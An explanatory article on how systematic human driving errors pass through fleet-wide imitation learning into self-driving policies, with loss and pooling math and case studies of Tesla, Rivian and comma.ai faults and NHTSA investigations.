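# How systematic local demonstrator errors spread through fleet-wide imitation learning

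## How many people's driving becomes one policy

Imitation learning programs a machine by example. People, called demonstrators, perform a task while sensors record what was in front of them and what they did. Engineers then fit a neural network to the recordings so that it acts as the people did. The fitted network is called the policy, and it maps what the machine observes to what it does. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the method's earliest successes. ALVINN was a 1988 Carnegie Mellon driving project whose small network turned a 30-by-32 camera image into a steering command.

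Carmakers now apply imitation learning to whole fleets. Customers' cars supply the recordings, the company merges them into one training set (the pooled data), and a single policy goes back out to the cars. Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the company's self-driving software goes to 1.3 million vehicles. A fleet of that size meets rare events that no test driver could stage. It also records drivers' habits, including systematic local errors, which are mistakes that many people make in the same direction in one context and seldom make elsewhere. A context is a recognisable set of conditions, such as a particular intersection or a type of sign. Adding more drivers does not average these errors out, and a policy that learns one can repeat it in every car.

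### From one drive to every car

For example, a customer driving herself home might come to a stop sign where a hedge hides the cross street. She doesn't stop until her front wheels are in the crosswalk, where she can see past the hedge. Her car records the approach on camera and logs her speed, steering and braking.

Most of what a car films never leaves it. Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the owner has to opt in before the company receives any clips for fleet learning, each clip lasts at most 30 seconds, and nothing links it to the owner or the car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that cars collect these clips only in limited scenarios and that the data may miss part of an event. The privacy is welcome, but it makes errors harder to investigate later, because ten odd clips from one driver look much the same as ten from different drivers.

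The car therefore has to choose what to upload. A Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes one way to do this. The company sends the cars a small classifier that takes the output of an intermediate layer of the network already running there and scores each scene for, say, how much it looks like a tunnel exit. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images, along with details such as location, speed, steering and braking. One version allows this at most once every 30 minutes. The patent does not prove that Tesla currently uses this method, and most of its examples concern recognising objects. But *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) described similar triggers catching rare moments of manual driving, and mentioned another signal, a gap between what the model predicted and what happened. If the policy predicted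 one action and the driver took another, either could have been wrong. A trigger of this kind finds interesting clips without checking that the driving in them is good.

In its privacy notice, Tesla says it uses such clips to teach a network what things like lane lines look like, and does not mention copying drivers. In his talks, Elluswamy describes a single network that takes in raw video and outputs the next steering and acceleration, trained partly on clips of manual driving. The electric-car maker Rivian has been more direct. In InsideEVs' *I Got A Sneak Peek At Rivian's Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving* (2025), a Rivian engineer explained that the company trains its driving model mainly on customers' driving and tries to have it reproduce only the good part. The model has no explicit rule for red lights. It slows for speed bumps because the drivers in the data did, and early versions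 also picked up bad habits such as rolling stops.

Training software cuts the clip of the driver at the hedge into pairs, each holding what the cameras showed at one moment and what she did at that moment, and adds them to the pool. The company trains a new version of the network on the whole pool, tests it and sends it out as a software update. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that new observations change what a robot does next without changing the parameters of its network, whereas training changes the parameters, and the new ones need validation before release. So her own car does not learn her habit on the way home. If the habit spreads, it spreads through the pool, and it can then appear in cities where she has never driven.

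After the update, she may stop driving by hand and supervise the policy instead. She would still be responsible for the car, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out about Tesla's system. Cars can also record takeovers, the moments when she takes back control.

### What the loss rewards

The simplest way to train on such pairs is behavioral cloning: supervised learning in which the network predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing and that the training procedure tries to make small. For behavioral cloning a standard choice is

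L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs in the pooled data, numbered i = 1 to N. In pair i, sᵢ is the situation (recent video, speed and the planned route) and aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took. The policy π gives that action a probability of π(aᵢ | sᵢ) in that situation. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. The loss is zero when the policy gives the demonstrated actions a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as their probabilities fall towards zero. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, π gives a probability density. If the policy's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the demonstrator's.

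Suppose the policy can either stop behind the line at the hedge or stop in the crosswalk, and the clip shows a stop in the crosswalk. A policy that gives the crosswalk a probability of 0.9 has a loss on this pair of −log 0.9, or about 0.11. A policy that gives it 0.1, and would therefore nearly always stop where traffic law requires, has a loss of about 2.30, roughly twenty times as much. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the law-abiding policy towards stopping in the crosswalk.

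Osa and colleagues describe the objective in behavioral cloning as representing the similarity between the demonstrated behavior and the learner's policy. The formula measures only that similarity and has no term for the stop line, a pedestrian or the law. Testing on recordings held back from training does not help, because the test measures the same similarity. A low loss on those recordings shows that the policy predicts drivers well, including their mistakes.

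Much of imitation learning's appeal also comes from the fact that its loss has no term for correct driving. Elluswamy's favourite example is a large puddle on a two-way road with nobody coming. A sensible driver goes around it through the oncoming lane, but Elluswamy argues that engineers would struggle to write code that weighs the discomfort of the puddle against the risk of the other lane. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he says that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with human ones. That may well be true for the puddle, but the loss cannot distinguish a value from a bad habit if people show both with the same regularity.

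Few companies rely on this loss alone. Rivian adds reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on scores for how its driving turns out. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo supplemented imitation with a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to other vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo has also said that pure end-to-end systems, which run from sensors to steering in one network, do not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. These additions can correct a human habit only if at least one of them bears on it. For example, a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles would not discourage a policy from stopping in an empty crosswalk.

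### Three kinds of error in the recordings

The recorded action can depart from the right one for quite different reasons. A rough way to write this, for an action that is a number, is

recorded action = right action + b(context) + d(recording) + e(moment)

The last term, e, covers slips. For example, a driver's wet shoe slides off the brake pedal and the car ends up half a metre over the line. This error is independent, meaning it gives no reason to expect the next driver to do the same.

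The term d stands for a disturbance that carries over from one moment to the next, known as temporally correlated noise. For example, a tired driver might stay 20 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre for a whole 30-second clip. If the training software samples that clip five times a second, it gets 150 pairs that all lean to the right, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 150. Another driver may lean to the left, so the disturbance need not have anything to do with the road.

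The remaining error is b, the systematic local error, which is caused by the place. The hedge blocks every driver's view, so driver after driver stops in the crosswalk. A reader of Understanding AI described a similar real case on a daily commute, a right-turn lane with a stop sign where only about half of the drivers stop. That figure is the reader's impression, not a count. The reader's explanation was that people who cross there on foot or by bicycle have become very wary, so the drivers who fail to stop seldom learn that it is dangerous and keep doing it.

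The terms can overlap. If a driver leans to the right on every trip and their car uploads many clips, the driver's habit looks like a shared one in the pooled data, and when the clips are anonymous, it is hard to tell that they come from one person.

### Errors that no demonstrator made

A policy can also go wrong when every demonstrator was right. *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), by the founder of comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, describes how this happened to the company's first design. The model was meant to predict the steering angle from the camera image, and the car would follow the prediction. The model had a very low loss on held-out data, but on the road it drove for maybe ten seconds before drifting to one side of the lane.

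In a recording, the next image is the result of the human driver's steering, however wrong the model's last prediction was. On the road, the model's own steering produces the next image, so each error moves the car slightly away from where the human would have been. Suppose each step shifts the car sideways by 5 millimetres, and the model acts 20 times a second. If the errors all push the same way, they add up to a metre after ten seconds. If their directions are random, they largely cancel, leaving a typical offset of about 7 centimetres, but even that grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. geohot says the errors have to be anti-correlated, meaning that something must detect the accumulated offset and steer against it. The company's first fix was a second model that estimated the car's position between the lane lines and steered it back to the middle.

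This is compounding error, and the simple sum probably understates it. Once the car drifts into states that no demonstrator visited, the policy has no examples to follow, so its next errors are likely to be larger. Osa and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which fails when a policy's actions affect what it sees next. More of the same data may not help. In an experiment described in Understanding AI, the computer scientist Stéphane Ross trained a network to play a kart-racing game by watching him. It crashed as often after a million frames of his driving as it had after a couple of thousand. When he took turns driving with the network and retrained it on his corrections, it was driving almost flawlessly by the third lap.

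Unlike drift, copied errors require faulty demonstrators and appear in situations that demonstrators visit all the time, so fixing one may not fix the other. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's current approach, describe a simulator learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The policy practises there under deliberate disturbances until it can recover from them, which directly addresses drift. But the simulator also supplies the actions that the policy learns to predict, and it is learned from the fleet's recordings. If most of the fleet stops in the crosswalk at the hedge, a policy trained this way could recover well from a gust of wind and still stop in the crosswalk.

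### Wrong by what measure

So far "error" has meant a departure from the right action, but people don't all agree on what the right action is. Errors can be measured against at least three standards: the law, safety and the driver's own intention.

The driver whose shoe slid off the pedal failed by her own standard, whether or not she broke the law. The commuter who drives past the stop sign does what he means to do and breaks the law, but on most days nobody gets hurt. The driver who goes around the puddle departs from the usual rule about lanes, and Elluswamy would call any other choice a mistake. Of these standards, safety is the hardest to judge from a recording. A clip shows only whether an accident happened that time, and at the right-turn lane the pedestrians are usually careful enough to prevent one.

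The measure used to judge demonstrations determines which ones count as faulty and are therefore candidates for removal. Agreement with other drivers cannot show whether something most drivers do is an error. That requires an outside standard, one that does not depend on what demonstrators usually do, such as a traffic law or a measured outcome.

Fleet operators usually start with a fault in a deployed car and ask whether the policy learned it from human drivers. They then need to predict which errors will survive pooling, and what changes when a disturbance lasts through a whole recording. They can use those predictions to search the data before training, then remove suspect demonstrations or give them less weight, using computed scores or human graders. An error that most demonstrators make needs a different correction, because the good examples are in the minority. The updated cars keep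 recording while the policy does much of the driving, so operators also have to keep old errors out of the next dataset.

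## Which driving faults can be traced to human drivers

When a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule in the way people do, it may have learned the fault from human drivers, but it may also have misread a sign or followed an outdated map. An engineer may have written the behaviour into the code, or the owner may have picked a setting that allows it. The cause matters because it determines the repair. Retraining on better driving may correct a habit that the network learned from thousands of clips, but it won't fix an outdated map.

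### Four tests

A fault probably came from the demonstrators if all of these hold:

1. Drivers often do the same thing in that context.
2. The company trained the policy on recordings of them doing it.
3. The policy does it in the same context, and seldom where drivers don't.
4. Nothing else explains it, such as perception (working out from the cameras what is there), maps, hand-written code or a user setting.

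Anyone can check drivers' habits by counting them from the roadside. The count has to come from the context where the fault appears, because people who stop properly at most signs may still roll past one hidden by a hedge.

Only the company can check its training data. Even if the fleet's cars drove past people making the mistake, or their own drivers made it, the footage may not have reached the training data, because the cars upload a small part of what they film and the company may discard some of that before training. The most direct way to check whether the footage caused the fault is to remove the suspect clips, retrain with everything else unchanged, and see whether the fault goes away. This is expensive for a full-size driving model, and none of the cases below includes such an experiment.

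Comparing error rates across locations can show whether the policy errs in the same places as people. If the policy copied an error from human drivers, it should make that error on a larger share of its passes through places where a larger share of drivers make it. For example, if 90% of drivers roll through one stop sign and 20% roll through another, the policy should roll through the first much more often. If the policy instead errs because it fails to detect faded paint, it should err wherever the paint has faded, regardless of what drivers do there. Data from a single location can't distinguish between these explanations.

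A car's fault can closely match a human driver's without having been learned from it, because the same surroundings affect both. A hedge that blocks a driver's view of a crosswalk also blocks the view of a camera mounted near her head. A policy trained only to avoid collisions, without human examples, might creep into the crosswalk for the same reason she does. Investigators therefore need to rule out other causes one by one, and each tends to leave its own trace. After a perception failure, the car's log may record a red light as green. Hand-written code often has sharp thresholds, and the effect of a user setting should disappear when someone changes the setting.

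Outsiders can therefore do the half of the work that relies on roadside observation, but the company holds most of the evidence needed for the rest, which limits how certain any public conclusion can be.

### A rolling stop that Tesla designed

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), could let them roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this and Tesla collects clips from drivers, so the case looks like a clear example of a copied habit.

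Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs by design, not because they had learned to from human drivers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes "rolling stop" as a function that the company designed. It worked only under seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

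A habit learned from recordings would be unlikely to have such exact limits. The speed cap of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, the sort of round figure an engineer might choose.

The function's history supports the same conclusion. Tesla introduced it in a software release of 20 October 2020. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss how it worked, decided on 20 January to disable it, and did so with an over-the-air update, without having to find bad clips or retrain a network. People at Tesla may well have thought of the function because drivers roll through stop signs, but even then the habit reached the cars through a design decision.

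Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denied that there was a fault. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), he said that there were "no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. Tesla's filing put the cap at nearly three times that speed.

Brad Templeton (2022) argues in the blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, and in the comments under it, that rolling stops at deserted intersections are safe. Many countries hardly use stop signs, and he says those countries have better safety records than the United States. They prefer yield signs, which drivers may roll past if nobody else has priority, or roundabouts, which drivers may enter at nearly full speed when the way is clear. He adds that a car at the permitted speed can stop in 1.1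 feet. He also considers the recall an odd use of regulatory power, because every other car on sale will drive straight through a stop sign unless its driver brakes.

The stopping distance is about right for very hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out any delay before the brakes act. At 2.5 metres per second, each tenth of a second adds 25 centimetres. Templeton accepts that the car could hit someone if its perception failed completely and the driver wasn't paying attention, but replies that this is true everywhere the system drives. The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence. A driver at a Dutch yield sign expects other people to roll, whereas a pedestrian at an American all-way stop may step out because the law requires the car to halt.

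In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Neither side had crash data that could settle the matter. After 15 months, Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, but it had first released the function to a limited group of early users, and only under those seven conditions.

A commenter under Templeton's post quoted a different objection, about consent, from Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety. Koopman said that people who chose the rolling-stop mode did not know exactly what it would do, yet would be liable if the car hit a child or a cyclist. Templeton agreed that many users did not know the car could roll through stops, though he thought the car did far more dangerous things.

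If Templeton is right that the designed rolling stop was illegal but safe, whether it counts as a fault depends on whether the standard is law or safety. His argument is harder to apply to a learned rolling stop, because the designed function checked for traffic, pedestrians and visibility every time, and a policy trained by behavioral cloning has no such checklist. It rolls in scenes that resemble those where people rolled, including the stop sign behind the hedge.

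### The rolled stop in Tesla's version 12 demonstration

In August 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a Model S running version 12 of FSD, with Ashok Elluswamy beside him. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that at one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign without stopping and drove over the painted stop line. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs in the data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

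The rolling stop looked the same as the one in the recall, but it probably had a different cause. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code for explicit control and that version 12 had almost none. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and learned from videos recorded by Teslas around the world. The rolling stop that Tesla had deliberately programmed was also gone, since Tesla had told NHTSA that it would stay disabled in all later releases.

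This case has better evidence on training than any other Tesla case. If Tesla had to train the system specially to obey stop signs, its ordinary training on human driving presumably didn't teach it to. Perception is a less likely cause, because a car that had missed the sign would have had little reason to slow down. But this was one stop on one drive, seen in a pixelated video, and the car could have misjudged the line's position or its own speed. Nobody has shown that drivers roll through that sign more often than through others.

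An earlier recall is a reason for some caution about attributing incomplete stops to imitation. In February 2023, six months before the demonstration, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles equipped with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the examples in the recall notice included cars that did not come to a complete stop. Tesla had already switched off the function that made incomplete stops by design, and it had not yet released version 12. Its software could therefore make incomplete stops without either that function or a network trained end to end on human driving. The case that version 12 learned them from human drivers rests on what Musk and Elluswamy said about how Tesla trained it.

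### How many drivers stop?

If Elluswamy's figure of 0.5% held at every stop sign, a policy that matched its training data would make a full stop about once in 200 approaches. But this is a company's own figure, and it was quoted during a promotional drive to explain a mistake that viewers had just seen. Kothari gives no sample size and no definition of a stop.

How a stop is defined could change the figure a great deal. An observer on the corner will probably count a car as stopped if it seems to pause, even though the car's speed record may show that it never fell below 1 mph. The figure also depends on whether it includes stops in the crosswalk and drivers who stopped only because another car was in the way. Drivers have to wait their turn at a busy all-way stop, so it is hard to believe that only one in 200 stops completely there. Tesla's figure would make more sense if it covered only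 stops behind the line, or only behaviour at empty intersections.

The independent figures available for comparison are rough. The newsletter reader mentioned earlier guessed that about half of drivers stopped at one right-turn lane, a hundred times Elluswamy's figure of 0.5%. An anonymous commenter on Templeton's post quoted a figure of roughly 115 tickets a day from one stop-sign camera in Washington, DC. The ticket count doesn't give a rate without a traffic count, but it allows a crude check. If 99.5% of drivers failed to stop and all of them got tickets, only about 116 cars a day would pass the camera, which seems very few for a site chosen for enforcement. Either most rolling stops there go unticketed, or far more than 0.5% of drivers stop.

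A proper roadside count would pick a set of intersections in advance, film every approach, record each car's lowest speed and where that occurred, and separate drivers who had to yield from those with a clear road. The rate of rolling stops would probably vary widely from sign to sign. That variation is more useful than an average for tracing a fault, because it can be compared with where the policy makes rolling stops.

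Even if half of drivers stop fully, rolling through stops is common enough for a network to learn, so the conclusion about version 12 doesn't depend on the exact figure. That figure matters more for predicting how often a policy will copy the behavior.

### Causes that other companies disclosed

The clearest attribution comes from the Rivian engineer who said that early versions of the company's model had picked up rolling stops from human drivers. The engineer worked on the system and could identify the source of the fault, which outsiders can rarely do. The account makes copying very likely, but it includes no rates, locations or experiment with the rolling-stop clips removed from the training data, so we don't know how much of the fault copying explains.

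comma.ai's first design is a useful contrast. Its car drifted as the model's own small errors accumulated, although the people in the recordings had kept to their lanes. Imitation learning produced that fault, but no demonstrator taught it, and removing bad drivers from the data would not have helped.

### Red lights at Joppa

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The opening summary from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The largest groups of incidents involved cars running red lights and cars moving into oncoming lanes.

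Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this partly from the state's police and transportation authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It said it understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but did not name a cause or describe the fix.

Cars that repeat a fault at one intersection could have learned a systematic local error from drivers in Joppa, but a confusing signal or an error in the map would also produce a cluster of faults there. The repetition makes a one-off slip less likely, but it does little to show which of the other explanations is correct.

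NHTSA's summary does not show that human drivers often run that light. The way some of the violations happened also makes it less likely that the cars copied them from people. People who run red lights tend to do so just after the light changes, when they would rather not brake, but in at least some of the crashes, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red.

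In one complaint from the investigation, vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, an owner on a trip in Florida wrote that the car waited at the front of the left lane for about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through the red light. There was no cross traffic. In another complaint, vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025), an owner returning to Boston from Washington reported that the car approached red lights at about 70 mph without slowing. Neither owner places the event in Joppa. The Florida car apparently responded to the light at first, while the other seems never to have responded, so the reports may not share a cause.

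A cloned policy can develop a fault even when the human drivers made no error. People waiting at a light usually set off at about the same time as the cars beside them. A network might learn to use those cars as its cue, and would then go straight ahead when the neighbouring lane gets a green turn arrow, even though every driver in the recordings would have waited for the right light. This is only a hypothesis about Joppa.

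Tesla could have fixed the fault in Joppa by correcting a map or by retraining the network, so the location of the fix doesn't establish that the cause was a map error. A company can correct a map at one intersection, while a retrained network may change its behaviour everywhere. But former employees told Reuters in 2026 that Tesla staff had filmed and annotated stop lights and road signs before the company's robotaxi launch in Austin, and had also trained the software on specific manoeuvres on particular streets.

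Other violations in the investigation are even less likely to be common human habits. NHTSA had reports of cars trying to enter roads the wrong way despite signs, and of cars going straight from turn-only lanes. Fortune listed the second error among the faults in the February 2023 recall, before version 12. That the older software also made this error suggests a problem with reading lanes or signs, though the later software could have the same fault for a different reason.

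### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a federal reporting order, and four media reports. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) counts these as 80 violations, although several reports can describe the same event.

On 3 December, NHTSA sent Tesla eleven detailed requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether the system's perception conflicted with the map, and what it planned to do. NHTSA also asks for the software and map versions, every related change Tesla has made and why, and Tesla's view of the causes.

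These answers could help narrow down the cause. If the log shows that the car detected a green light when the light was red, the fault is probably in perception. If the car correctly detected red, had no conflict with its map and still planned to go, the fault lies in how it chose its action, and learned behaviour becomes a serious candidate. But none of the requests explicitly covers training data, so Tesla could answer them all without establishing whether drivers in its recordings had also gone through red lights.

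Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (January 2026), Tesla said it still had to review 8,313 records by hand and could do about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February for most of the requests, including the one about causes. Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed incident reports. NHTSA's March memo of the same title (2026) extended the deadline to 13 April for the answers on Tesla's internal analyses and software changes, which are the most likely to explain Joppa.

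The FSD investigation that NHTSA upgraded to a more advanced stage in March concerns crashes in poor visibility, Electrek reported. In May, Reuters still listed the separate red-light investigation among four active ones into Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The cause at Joppa remains unknown to the public.

### Speeding

Cars could easily pick up speeding from people, since so many drivers speed on the same roads every day. But a car's speeding also has unusually many other possible explanations.

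In its May 2026 investigation, Reuters interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who annotate the fleet's clips for training. Five of the former employees said that clips of cars driving on FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and managers gave the problem low priority. One said that labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25-mph zone. Reuters did not see the clips, and the former employees' recollections do not establish the rate of speeding or list the roads where it happened.

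Drivers' habits could explain why a car goes a few miles an hour over the limit along with everyone around it. They are a poor explanation for a car going 60 mph in a 25-mph zone, because few people do that. The car may have misread a sign or used a map that gave the road the limit of a faster one nearby.

For the 20-to-30-mph cases, the labeler's account of the timing points to the Mad Max setting. If the speeding rose when Mad Max arrived, owners may have chosen it by selecting that mode. But the mode could itself rely on imitation. Tesla might have built it by raising a speed cap in code or by training it on clips of faster drivers. In the second case, the owner's choice would decide only which human habit the car copied. Driving the same roads in several modes would help test this. Speeding that appears only in Mad Max would suggest that the mode is responsible. If the car also speeds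 in its calmest mode, mainly on roads where drivers speed and not on others with the same limit, imitation becomes much more likely.

A newer complaint concerns cars with no owner behind the wheel. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media videos supplied by the petitioner, with no crashes or injuries, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) notes that this is not yet a defect investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide on it, until about 21 January 2027.

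A robotaxi has no owner to pick the Mad Max setting, so a private customer's choice is an unlikely cause, although Tesla could choose a driving style for its whole fleet. In school zones, the lower speed limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light flashes, and a car can fail to detect that it is in force or rely on a map with the wrong times. It could also detect the limit but keep up with human drivers who exceed it, as its demonstrators may have done. The car's record of the limit it had registered at the time would help distinguish these causes.

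We can't calculate a rate from four incidents without knowing the number of trips through school zones, and even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Lambert suspects that NHTSA counted cars that Tesla had registered in Texas, some of which may not be in service. The article also mentions videos from the Austin launch in June 2025 that showed robotaxis speeding, and speeding was among the faults in the February 2023 recall. Tesla's cars have evidently had trouble with speed limits through several generations of software, which makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to imitation.

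### Verdicts

The table applies the four tests to each case. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Fault | Drivers often do it there | Training data contained it | Policy does it in the same context | Other causes excluded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops before the 2022 recall | Likely | Unknown | Only under seven programmed conditions | No, Tesla designed the function | Not learned |
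| Rolled stop in the version 12 demonstration | Likely, but 0.5% is unchecked | Very likely, from Tesla's account | One example | Mostly | Probably learned from drivers |
| Rolling stops in early Rivian models | Likely | Yes, by the engineer's account | No locations given | Not shown | Very probably learned from drivers |
| Lane drift in comma.ai's first design | No | No | No | Accumulated model error explains it | Not copied |
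| Red lights at Joppa | No evidence | Unknown | Unknown, though incidents repeat at one intersection | No | Unknown, copying doubtful |
| Speeding in customers' Teslas | Yes, for modest speeding | Unknown | Unknown | No, "Mad Max" and wrong limits remain | Possibly learned in part |
| Robotaxis in school zones | Plausible | Unknown | Four alleged incidents | No | Unknown |

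## Which errors survive when data from many drivers are pooled

Most mistakes that drivers in a fleet make never appear in the policy trained on their data. If one driver brakes too late and another too early, a network trained on both learns to brake at about the right time. But rolling stops survived at Rivian, and probably at Tesla. An error survives when enough drivers share it in one context and the network can recognise that context. How many drivers are enough depends on how the policy selects an action from what it has learned.

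### Averaging a distance

The simplest case is an action that is a number, such as where a car stops at the sign behind the hedge. Suppose n drivers each contribute one stop, and driver i stops xᵢ = b + uᵢ metres past the right place. All drivers share the bias b. Each driver's own deviation uᵢ has mean zero and variance σ², and any two drivers' deviations have correlation ρ. A flexible network trained with squared loss on plenty of data predicts the average action in each situation, so the policy's error is the average of the xᵢ.

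The expected squared error of that average is b² plus the variance of the average deviation. The sum of the n deviations has variance nσ² from the individual drivers and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs of drivers. Dividing by n² gives

expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding drivers shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/n. With b = 0.3 m, σ = 0.5 m and ρ = 0, the expected squared error is 0.34 m² for one driver, 0.115 m² for ten and 0.0925 m² for a hundred. It levels off at 0.09 m², which means that the policy still stops 30 cm too far forward. With ρ = 0.2, it levels off at 0.14 m², a typical error of about 37 cm.

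The correlation ρ covers influences that affect many drivers at once but change over time. In a rainy week everyone may stop a little long, and in a week of low sun everyone may brake early. Adding drivers from the same week doesn't remove this error, but adding recordings from other weeks does. The hedge is there every week, so its effect belongs in b, and more weeks won't help. In recordings from a single week the two look identical. (Moments within one recording are correlated too, so n has to count drivers and not video frames.)

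The formula also holds only if every driver has equal weight. If one driver supplies half of the clips, that driver's deviation has a weight of one half and adds σ²/4 to the expected squared error, however many other people contribute.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby that applies the same algebra to averaging the predictions of several models. The squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as their spread around the average. In the example with ρ = 0 and very many drivers, subtracting the disagreement of 0.25 from the individual error of 0.34 leaves 0.09. If all drivers stop exactly 30 cm too far forward, their disagreement is zero, so pooling their data does not reduce the error. Wood and colleagues stress that the result holds only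 for squared loss and a plain average. When a group decides by majority vote, disagreement can help or hurt, depending on what the right answer is.

### Choosing between actions

Averaging makes little sense when drivers choose between distinct actions. If half of them pass a stalled car on the left and half on the right, a policy trained with squared loss averages the two and steers into the car. The logarithmic loss used in behavioral cloning avoids this because it makes the network learn the whole distribution of actions. If 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 30% stop, the policy with the lowest loss gives those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

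The car still has to do one or the other. If it samples from the probabilities, it rolls on 70% of its approaches, as the drivers did. If it sharpens, always choosing the most probable action, it rolls every time. Engineers can also set a temperature τ between these extremes by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the policy rolls 70% of the time, at τ = 0.5 about 84%, and at τ = 0.1 more than 99.9%. For an error that only 30% of drivers make, the same temperatures give 30%, 16% and less than 0.1%. Sharpening therefore removes errors that a minority of drivers make, but causes the car to make the majority's errors every time.

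When there are two possible actions, an error survives pooling if more than half of drivers make it. When there are more than two, the wrong action only has to be the most common. If 40% of drivers stop in the crosswalk, 35% stop behind the line and 25% roll through, a sharpened policy always stops in the crosswalk, although most drivers did something else.

Pooling data from more drivers makes the majority's choice more predictable, whether it is right or wrong. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives a standard bound for n voters who err independently, each with a probability of at most δ, where δ is below one half. The majority is wrong with a probability of at most exp(−2n(1/2 − δ)²). For a hundred drivers choosing between two actions, each erring 30% of the time, that is about 0.03%. By symmetry, if each driver errs 70% of the time, the majority is right with a probability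 of at most about 0.03%.

The paper used language models to represent human voters, with five runs per voter, and the resulting votes were far from independent. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the group that the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

### A habit confined to one context

Suppose that stop signs hidden by hedges make up 0.1% of the pooled data, and that 70% of drivers make an error there. The error rate in the rest of the data is 2%, and most drivers act correctly in each of the other situations. The error rate for the whole pool is then 0.001 × 70% + 0.999 × 2%, or 2.07%.

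| | Share of data | Drivers' error rate | Policy that samples | Policy that sharpens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signs | 0.1% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Everywhere else | 99.9% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Whole pool | 100% | 2.07% | 2.07% | 0.1% |

Sharpening cuts the overall error rate by a factor of twenty, but it makes every car err at the hidden signs. A company that tracks only the overall rate would think it had nearly solved the problem.

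This assumes that the network can distinguish hidden signs from other signs. If it instead lumps them together with nine times as many similar cases where the error rate is 2%, the error's share of the merged group is (70% + 9 × 2%)/10, or 8.8%. A sharpened policy never makes an error with a share that small, so it stops properly even at the hedge. Merging the hidden signs with only 0.42 times as many ordinary cases is enough to prevent the error, because it brings the error's share below one half.

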